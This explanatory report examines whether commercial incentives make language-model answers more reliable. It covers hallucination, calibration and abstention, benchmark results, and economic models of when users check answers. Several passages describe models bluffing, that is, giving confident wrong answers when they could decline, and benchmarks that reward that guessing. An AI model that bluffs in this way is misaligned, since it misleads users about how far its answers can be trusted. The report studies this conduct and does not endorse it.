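# Do market incentives make AI model outputs more reliable?

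## What do reliability and market incentives mean here?

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to text. They power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and many products sold under other companies' names. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times its revenue a year earlier, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

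These programs also state falsehoods, cite sources that do not exist, and can give different answers to the same question at different times. A company that sells them has a commercial reason to fix these problems, because people would rather pay for right answers than wrong ones. But it could also spend the money on other things, some of which may be more profitable. A market incentive is a chance to earn or lose money by doing one thing rather than another. Here the incentives concern everyday errors, not catastrophic risks from AI, which are a separate subject.

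### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. It processes the text so far, including the user's question, any attached document and any answer already written, then computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one and repeats. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. The model doesn't look anything up unless an engineer has added a step for that.

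The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to a research paper, points out that this text has no true-or-false labels, so the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate. Those examples are enough for it to learn spelling and bracket matching, which follow rules, and errors of that kind disappear as models grow. But no pattern predicts something like a pet's birthday, so the model can produce a plausible date that is false.

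Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In one common method, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's explainer, cites evidence that such methods reduce some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. It argues that others persist partly because the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

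Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a "hallucination". The term covers invented court cases and wrong dates, but not misspellings. Hallucinations are hard to catch because they read like everything else the model writes. When a person talks fluently and specifically, that is some evidence of knowledge, since most people falter outside the subjects they know. A model's fluency comes from pretraining and can continue on subjects where its answers are unreliable. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites work in which users based their trust on fluency, tone and apparent authority, often overlooking accuracy. Shao also cautions that researchers have not yet properly tested how persuasive hallucinations are.

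Developers have two standard remedies for hallucinations, grounding and guardrails. Grounding makes a model answer from retrieved documents instead of from memory alone, as when a chatbot searches the web. A guardrail is a check around the model that blocks, corrects or flags bad outputs before they reach the user, such as a program that looks up every court case in a draft and removes those it cannot find. Shao judges that both can improve accuracy but that hallucinations persist.

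### Four parts of reliability

Reliability is how dependably a model gives correct answers, repeats them when asked again, and signals when it can't answer correctly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a stricter definition from software engineering: the probability that a model produces failure-free responses over a specified number of future tasks, in specified domains and conditions. This probability falls as the number of tasks grows. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, the chance of a hundred correct answers in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The domain matters too, so a buyer learns little from a reliability figure without knowing which questions the model was tested on.

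Correctness is agreement with the facts. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. Correctness can be hard to score because a test that checks answers against a list of accepted ones will mark a valid answer wrong if the list omits it, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes.

Faithfulness is agreement with a document supplied by the user or the system. If a lease requires sixty days' notice and the model's summary says thirty, the summary is unfaithful, whatever notice periods are usual elsewhere. An answer can also be faithful but false, because the source itself is wrong. Shao describes how Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with search results, presented an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Grounding answers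 in documents therefore makes their accuracy depend less on the model's memory and more on the choice of documents.

Consistency means that a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January. All three were wrong, as the correct date is in the autumn. Someone who asked only once would have had no sign that the answer was unreliable.

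In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successes *p*, and scoring the task as (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task also scores 1 if the agent fails every time, so consistency is of little use to a customer without correctness. They also check whether a harmless rewording changes the result, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription".

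The remaining part is knowing when to abstain. Abstention is a model's declining to answer or saying that it does not know. OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model scores higher if only correct answers are counted, but when the newer model answered, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one. Both models date from 2025, so these percentages are of little use for judging current products, but the trade-off is general.

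To abstain when it should, a system needs a usable measure of confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration alone is not quite enough, because a model that gets 60% of questions right and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separately whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want developers to make calibration a primary target of both training and testing. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, they describe confident hallucinations and inappropriate refusals as two symptoms of a lack of calibration.

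How often a model should abstain is partly a commercial decision. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) follows a line of research that treats refusal as an option whose usefulness depends on the task, rather than as a failure. Shao calls hallucinations structurally inevitable, while OpenAI says they are not, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The two positions are closer than they seem, since a model that declined every question would never hallucinate but would have no paying customers. For any other model, a company has to choose how many useful answers to give up to avoid false ones, and that choice depends partly on what customers will pay for.

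Rabanser and colleagues, who study agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software), exclude raw accuracy from reliability. Their four dimensions are consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and limits on the harm a failure does. They reason that a highly capable system can be erratic and a weaker one dependable within its limits, which is a good reason to measure accuracy separately. For a question about markets, a broader definition that includes accuracy is more useful, because a buyer who gets the same wrong answer every time has not got what they paid for.

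### Who sells what to whom

A provider is a company that develops and sells a model. A deployer is a company or public body that builds the model into a product or its own work. For example, a bank that puts a chat assistant on its website is a deployer. The bank writes the instructions, connects its own documents, perhaps adds guardrails, and deals with the customer, who may never see the provider's name. Either the provider or the deployer can introduce an error. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. Whatever the technical cause, the people who relied on it were dealing with the city.

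Most people's first contact with a provider is a free chatbot, which advertisers now partly fund. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month plan. The more expensive personal plans and the business and education plans have no ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The system matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, during the test, to past chats. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by the end of August ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and that advertisers in most campaigns bid by the click or by outcome. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The August rate was well below the pace needed to reach the 2026 figure.

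Subscriptions are the older consumer business. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company introduced them as people demanded "more capability and reliability". This is a seller's account, and it does not separate capability from reliability. Subscribers pay the same fee whether this week's answers were good or bad, so the company is rewarded for better answers later, when subscribers renew or move to a more expensive plan.

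Developers and businesses can also buy access through an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. They typically pay by the token. Friar describes spending there as growing "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered", but under per-token pricing a wrong answer costs as much as a right one of the same length, and a customer who has to ask again pays again. Friar mentions outcome-based pricing as something for the future.

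Large business customers pay far more per account. More than 11,900 organisations and heavy individual users each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). The top five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Nolan, and nearly half of revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers of that size can expect a hearing when they complain about errors, whereas a free user's main recourse is to leave.

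### Where the money could push

Markets could reward reliability in several ways. A company with a more dependable model might charge a higher price, or win customers from a rival and keep them. A reputation for accuracy might help it sell its next product, and fewer errors might lower its legal costs. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. However, the concerns people report in a survey can differ from what they pay for.

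Market incentives could also work against reliability. Checking an answer takes computing time, so a company that competes on speed or low price has a reason to skip the check. A company that depends on advertising needs people to keep coming back, and agreeable answers may bring them back as well as true ones do. Developers also care about their rank on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Most of these, as OpenAI itself complains, rank models by their share of right answers and treat a wrong answer the same as declining to answer.

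OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers and that it does not optimise for time spent in the product. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot audit these promises because they cannot see the training data or the fine-tuning. Even if OpenAI keeps its promises, it could still have little financial reason to spend on the accuracy of answers that nobody pays for directly.

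The question is whether the chance of profit causes models to become more reliable, by how much, and for whose uses. Causation is hard to establish because models can improve while companies make money without the money being the reason. Accuracy may rise as a by-product of greater capability, or because the researchers care about it. Some companies also have duties besides profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Ideally, we would compare these companies with the same companies in a world where errors cost them no money. Nobody can observe that world, so we have to rely on indirect evidence such as prices, customers' choices and spending.

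The size of an improvement also has to be judged against what the task requires. Market incentives might halve a model's error rate and still leave the model unfit for a task in which one mistake in a thousand is too many.

Reliability could improve for uses that bring in more money and lag for the rest, and an average over all uses would hide the difference. A programmer who pays by the token, a hospital with a contract and a free user asking about a rash may all rely on closely related models, but they bring in very different sums. When OpenAI began testing ads, it kept them away from health, mental health and politics, so a free user's question about a drug dose earned nothing from advertisers, while a question about which tent to buy might have earned something.

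## How reliable are model outputs, and are they improving?

On most tests that allow a comparison, the best models of late 2026 make fewer errors than those of a year earlier, but error rates depend heavily on the task. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 family, from August 2025, had a false-claim rate as low as about 1% on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics. On the paper's own test, which covers obscure material and asks for a source for each claim, the standard GPT-5 had an average hallucination rate of 72%.

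A trend therefore has to come from repeating one test over time, and few tests stay useful for long. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, the short-question test from the previous section. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so the test can measure little further improvement.

### A test that counts wrong answers against the model

The best record of change over the past year comes from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The version launched in November 2025 had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy for leading models. To answer one question, a model must give the heating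 value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

The model gets no documents and no web search. Its instructions are to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model then marks each answer as correct (24.8, for the coke question), partly correct (25), incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the three measures are:

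- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the share of all questions answered correctly.
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct.
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It runs from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. In December 2026 the top model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The other figures follow by calculation. If right answers minus wrong answers is 67, and right answers are 79%, then 12% of answers were wrong. The model failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, and 12 out of 21 is a hallucination rate of about 57%. (Both published figures are rounded,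 so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

About one in eight of Fable 5.2's answers was wrong, on questions chosen for their difficulty. The 57% is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it did not get right, so it does not mean that more than half of what Fable 5.2 writes is false. On the rest of those questions, it declined to answer or was partly right.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the 4.2% rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The rate measures wrong answers as a share of the responses that were not correct. Voss misreads it as a share of all responses when writing that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". If Carbon got at least 45% right, then at most 55% of its responses were not correct, and at most 2.3% of all its responses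 (4.2% of 55%) were wrong.

Carbon's net score was no higher than the third-place score of 64, so it answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. Out of a hundred hard questions, Fable 5.2 answers 79 correctly and 12 incorrectly, while Carbon answers between 45 and 65 correctly and about 2 incorrectly.

Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is more reliable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, but only because Jackson and colleagues count one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, and a user may have good reason to choose a different penalty. Carbon would come out ahead if a wrong answer did enough harm relative to the good a right answer does. The threshold is somewhere between 1.3 and 3.5 times as much harm as good, depending on Carbon's true accuracy. The harm is probably below that threshold for someone brainstorming for a pub quiz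 and surely above it for someone checking a drug interaction.

A model that declined every question would get a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth out of 36 models at launch, ahead of 33 that were then on sale or free to download.

### Knowing more and declining more

The top net score has risen quickly. At launch it was 4.8, for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 13 later that month. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 by April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44 in September. Fable 5.2 had reached 67 by December.

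The last step isn't strictly comparable with the others. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which dropped questions so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone. Fable 5.2 was tested on this harder version, so the rise from 44 to 67 probably understates the improvement. The change should affect the hallucination rate less, because that rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and nearly every model answered the dropped questions correctly.

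There is no sign that developers trained their models on the test's answers, even though Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions. If they had, models should score higher on the public questions than on the private ones. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, scores on the public questions were 0.2 points lower on average, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated. Developers may well have trained on similar material, however.

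A model can raise its net score by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of those it would get wrong. The table shows these two effects separately for four leading models, using accuracy and net scores published by Artificial Analysis or its researchers. The last three columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model and date | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
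|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 5 | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 (v1.1) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | 57% |

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, gives a hallucination rate of 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. This agrees with the calculated 49%, allowing for rounding.

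Anthropic's top model, Fable 5.2, gives wrong answers 12% of the time, down from 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus a year ago. But it isn't any better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. In those cases, it is somewhat more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong answer. If Fable 5.2 had the older model's hallucination rate, it would score about 69, slightly more than it does now. If it had the older model's accuracy instead, it would score about zero, so on this comparison, the whole gain comes from knowing more.

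The net score rose by 24 points in the most recent step, from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and abstention contributed a small part of that rise. Greater accuracy accounts for 19 to 21 of the points, depending on which change one counts first, and a lower hallucination rate accounts for the other 3 to 5.

Google's hallucination rates, by contrast, fell. At launch, Artificial Analysis put the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro at more than three times the 26% of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, which means roughly 80% or above. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon and its sibling, Gemini 4 Argon, were both at 4%. If Carbon still gave wrong answers at the 80% rate, its net score would be 27 to 42 points lower.

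A fall that large in a year is hard to explain as a side effect of knowing more facts, and it looks like a deliberate change by Google. The launch results support this reading, because models with equal knowledge differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer when they could have declined. Jackson and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but the hallucination rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. That is about 39 wrong answers per hundred questions for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5. The two OpenAI models in the previous section differed even more, although they had nearly equal accuracy and came from the same company.

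There are two reasons not to assume that a developer can set the bluffing rate wherever it likes. First, to decline well, a model has to distinguish the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right, and one that can't will withhold correct answers along with wrong ones. Carbon's accuracy is lower than Fable 5.2's, and its caution may explain some of that gap. Second, every model in this test had instructions to decline when unsure. A low rate here shows that a model can follow that instruction, but a chatbot without it may behave differently.

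Newer models have sometimes hallucinated more than older ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering. Their system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and limitations) reported that on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, as AA-Omniscience does, gives o3 a net score of 26 against o1's 31.

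o3 did better on a later test than its bad reputation would suggest. *HalluWorld* (2026) measures hallucination against small artificial worlds whose contents the researchers know completely. On a subset that was hard for many models, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate of any model, at 15.5%. GPT-5.5, released a year later, had 17.1%. The difference is small and the subset has only twelve parts, so this result doesn't establish that o3 is the better model. Still, a year of progress brought no visible improvement on this subset, while scores on AA-Omniscience rose steeply. Recalling facts about the world and keeping track of a described scene seem to be separate abilities, and the first has improved faster.

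### Getting it right every time

In AA-Omniscience, each model gets each question once. In November 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a test that repeats its questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model must look at a photograph of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

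The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three close variants, which change details such as the wording or objects but need the same reasoning. Pass@k means success in at least one of *k* attempts, and pass^k means success in all *k*. Kelly and colleagues extend pass^k to whole families, so that a model has to succeed "across both repeated runs and closely related variants". With four attempts at each of four prompts, a model must get all sixteen answers right to pass a family (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

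On a single attempt, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. They succeeded on every attempt for an average of 85.8% of families, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models did so for 18.6%.

Some drop is inevitable because small error rates add up over many attempts. A model that is right 98% of the time has a 92% chance of being right four times in a row (0.98 to the 4th power), but only a 13% chance of being right a hundred times. It is therefore a poor choice for a hundred-step job if one bad step spoils the result.

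That arithmetic assumes errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one attempt doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. In practice, errors cluster. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If its errors were independent, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978^16). It passed 92.4%, so most of its mistakes must have fallen in a small number of families.

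When a model's errors cluster in certain tasks, a deployer can find those tasks by testing and give them to a person or a different program. Clustering is less helpful to a user who checks an answer by asking again, because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

Many of the tasks that models do poorly on involve pictures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A business that uses a model only for text should expect a better result than 85.8% on tasks this simple.

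There are other reasons not to read 85.8% as leading models' success rate on simple tasks. The researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts, which excluded easy questions that no model gets wrong. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes on these prompts, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the top models' score. Nobody has published how often a person succeeds on all sixteen of sixteen attempts.

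Claude Fable 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience but passed fewer of the families (73.7%) than Gemini 4 Carbon (80.5%). A buyer who wants obscure facts might therefore reasonably choose a different model from a buyer who wants the same simple task done correctly every day.

### Answers that come with sources

Both tests leave out web search, which many commercial products use. Search should help, since a model can look things up instead of guessing. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to measure how much it helps when the questions are hard and the conversation is long.

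They wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model, playing the user, asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims. For the first three subjects, an automated judge picked out individual claims, fetched the full text of the cited documents, and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looked for software packages and functions that don't exist, and marked the whole response as a hallucination if it found any.

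| Model | Average hallucination rate without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Both models are now about a year old, and their successors would probably do better. Within families, newer and larger models did better in the same test. The smallest GPT-5 averaged 85.1%, the standard GPT-5 71.8%, and GPT-5.2 58.8%, where lower is better. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether a source supported the claim, and the two humans agreed with each other 93% of the time. Judging errors of that size could move the rates by several points, but they couldn't reduce a rate of 30% to 3%.

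The more lasting finding is that search removes bad references much more effectively than it removes claims the cited source does not support. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But the share of GPT-5.2's claims that went beyond what the cited source supported fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues blame part of this on PDFs, which the models could find but often could not open.

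Search changes the kind of error that users face. An invented source is easy to expose because anyone who looks for it will fail to find it, but users have to open and read a real source to discover that it doesn't support the claim. Search can therefore reduce the number of errors while making those that remain take longer to find.

Search did not always lower the hallucination rate. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. On programming, Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search. Neither increase is large enough to show that search does harm, but these results would not support a company's claim that search cures hallucination.

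Outside programming, hallucination rates tended to rise with each turn of a conversation, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. In programming, the rate fell, probably because users move from broad requests to narrow ones, which give the model less opportunity to make things up.

In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues also asked models about artworks and papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented items and to give false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure paper leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none. If so, the most dangerous questions are those on subjects that the training data covers only slightly.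 Much professional work involves such questions, because the common cases are easy and people pay for help with the rare ones.

Working from a supplied document is usually easier for models than recall or search, but measured error rates also depend on the test here. Vectara, a company that sells search software, runs a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a text. In early 2025 the best models did so in about 1% of summaries. Late that year, several leading models went above 10% because Vectara had switched to longer and more difficult documents.

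For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge about 3,000 answers that four consumer assistants (ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity) gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

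These figures count more than hallucinations, since an answer could also fail for leaving out context or presenting opinion as fact. They also describe products from mid-2025, several model generations ago. But as in HalluHard, errors in connecting an answer to its source were more common than outright fabrication. The study also tested the products the public uses, which few benchmarks do. This matters because a company may top a leaderboard with its best model and serve a cheaper one to free users.

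### What the trend can and cannot show about its cause

Reliability improved during a year in which AI companies' revenues grew enormously, but much of the improvement could be a by-product of greater capability. Larger models tend to remember more facts, as Artificial Analysis observed at launch, and developers build them for many reasons, such as better programming and mathematics. Most of Anthropic's gain on AA-Omniscience came from remembering more facts, so it is weak evidence about incentives.

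Gains from abstention are better evidence because abstaining has drawbacks for the developer. A model that declines to answer more often gives up some right answers, looks less impressive in demonstrations and scores lower on tests that count only correct answers. Jackson and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate, so a stronger model does not automatically hallucinate less. Google presumably considered the drawbacks acceptable when it cut its rate from about 80% to 4%.

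The scores cannot show why. Google may have been responding to business customers who complained about errors, to embarrassment over its AI summaries in search, or to the test itself. AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, and by April 2026 Artificial Analysis was counting it towards its overall ranking of models, which gave every developer a new reason to make its models guess less. That would also be a market incentive if buyers use the ranking, but a different one from customers noticing errors and switching to a competitor.

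Differences between companies also fit poorly with the simplest account of incentives, in which the company that depends most on business customers has the lowest hallucination rate and the one that depends on advertising cares less about errors. In November 2025 the results fit that account, with Anthropic's models holding the three lowest rates. A year later, the flagship model from Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, had a rate of 4%, while Anthropic's flagship had a rate of about 57%. Two companies are too few to refute the account, and Google also sells to businesses. A better test would compare the same company's products across customers who lose different amounts from an error, or track how sales change when a model's error rate changes.

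## When does a company profit from making its model more reliable?

Customers who lose more from an error should put more value on avoiding one. How much they would pay for a more reliable model depends largely on whether they check its answers, because someone who checks everything already avoids most of the harm. A company's chance of profiting from better reliability therefore depends partly on whether its customers check.

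### The user's decision to check

Suppose a right answer is worth *v* to the user, and a wrong answer causes a loss of *L* if the user relies on it unchecked. The model's error rate is *p*. A full check takes time or money worth *c* and catches every error. The user throws away any answer found to be wrong and gets nothing from it.

On average, an answer is worth (1 − *p*)*v* − *c* if the user checks it and (1 − *p*)*v* − *pL* if they don't. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the average loss it prevents, *pL*, is greater than *c*.

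If *v* is $10, *L* is $500 and *c* is $5, checking pays at any error rate above 1%:

| Error rate | Better choice | Value per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Check | $9.00 − $5.00 = $4.00 |
| 5% | Check | $9.50 − $5.00 = $4.50 |
| 0.5% | Don't check | $9.95 − $2.50 = $7.45 |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% adds 50 cents of value per answer. Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% adds $2.95, mostly because the user can stop checking answers. A user who kept checking out of habit would get only $4.95 in total from each answer.

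Above the 1% threshold, reducing the error rate is worth 10 cents per percentage point to the user, because the check already catches the errors and the only gain is fewer wasted answers. Below the threshold, the user doesn't check, so each avoided error also saves $500, and the reduction is worth $5.10 per percentage point. At the threshold, an answer is worth $4.90 whether or not the user checks it, but the user's willingness to pay for further improvement rises 51-fold.

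Users with different amounts at stake reach the threshold at different points. Here are three who differ only in *L*:

| Loss from an unchecked error | Stops checking below | Gain from 10% to 5% | Gain from 5% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 25% | $1.50 | $1.35 |
| $500 | 1% | $0.50 | $2.95 |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | $0.50 | $0.45 |

The person with $50,000 at stake gains the least from the larger improvement, because even at 0.5% they have to check everything. So the customers with the most to lose may not pay the most for a somewhat better model.

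Some customers gain nothing from an improvement until it is large. If an answer is worth $10 and checking it costs $12, the customer will either rely on the answer unchecked or not use the model. If a wrong answer would cost $500, relying on it makes sense only when the error rate is below about 2%, so a model that improves from 10% to 5% is still useless to this customer. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which looks at AI in regulated firms, similarly distinguishes tasks by the cost of checking. A tool that pulls fields out of documents can pay for itself even if staff review every output, because checking a field is much cheaper than finding it. In work that depends on judgement, checking can cost nearly as much as deciding, and then the tool doesn't pay for itself.

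People can check AI output more or less thoroughly. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of a worker using AI, the worker chooses how thoroughly to check and redoes the task after catching an error. Longer outputs also take more work to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a reader has to check to trust a whole document. Suppose a document is equally likely to contain two false claims or none, and the reader wants to be at least 80% sure it has none after a spot check finds no errors. The reader must check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. Two errors in 80 claims is a much lower error rate than two in 10, yet the check takes eight times as much work. A company could therefore lower its model's error rate per claim but leave customers with more checking than before if the model also writes longer answers.

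### Knowing which answers to check

The threshold calculation assumes that the user knows the error rate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) assumes instead that users may know a model's overall benchmark results but not how reliable it is on the question they are asking. They then have to check every answer or none.

Good calibration removes some of that problem, and it can be worth more than accuracy. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful, including 48 of the 50 errors. The user checks only the marked answers, for $500, and loses $1,000 on the two unmarked errors. The 950 right answers are worth $9,500, which leaves $8,000, or $8.00 per answer. A model with a tenth of the errors but no warnings yields $7.45 per answer. These numbers are invented and the warnings are very good, but the example shows why *The Checking Problem* advises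 buyers to stop asking vendors how accurate a system is and ask instead whether it flags its likely errors and whether its citations can be traced.

### From the user's gain to the company's profit

An improvement is profitable if the company's share of what users gain is greater than the cost of the work. Suppose users ask 10 million questions with $500 at stake on each, and the company collects half of what they gain. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% brings in $2.5 million, and cutting it from 5% to 0.5% brings in another $14.75 million. If each step costs $8 million, the first loses $5.5 million and the second makes $6.75 million. Together they make $1.25 million, but a company that requires every project to pay for itself would never fund the first, so it would never reach the second.

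The company may collect less than half of the gain. Per-token fees don't rise when answers get better, so the company has to raise its prices, win customers from competitors, or hope that people ask more questions once they no longer have to check the answers. All of these require customers to notice that the model has improved.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how badly a market can work when buyers can't judge quality. In its example, owners know the quality of their own used cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. Quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, so buyers will pay only 0.75.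 At a lower price, the owners of the best remaining cars also refuse to sell, and buyers still value the average car on offer at three quarters of the price, so no car sells at any price.

AI companies sell a great deal, so this extreme case doesn't describe their market. They have brand names, which Akerlof lists among the remedies along with guarantees and licensing, and independent tests reveal some of their products' quality. But a milder version of the problem remains. When buyers judge a product by the average of a group, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group, and little goes to the seller who paid for it. If people conclude from one chatbot's mistakes that "AI makes things up", a provider with a more reliable model shares the blame.

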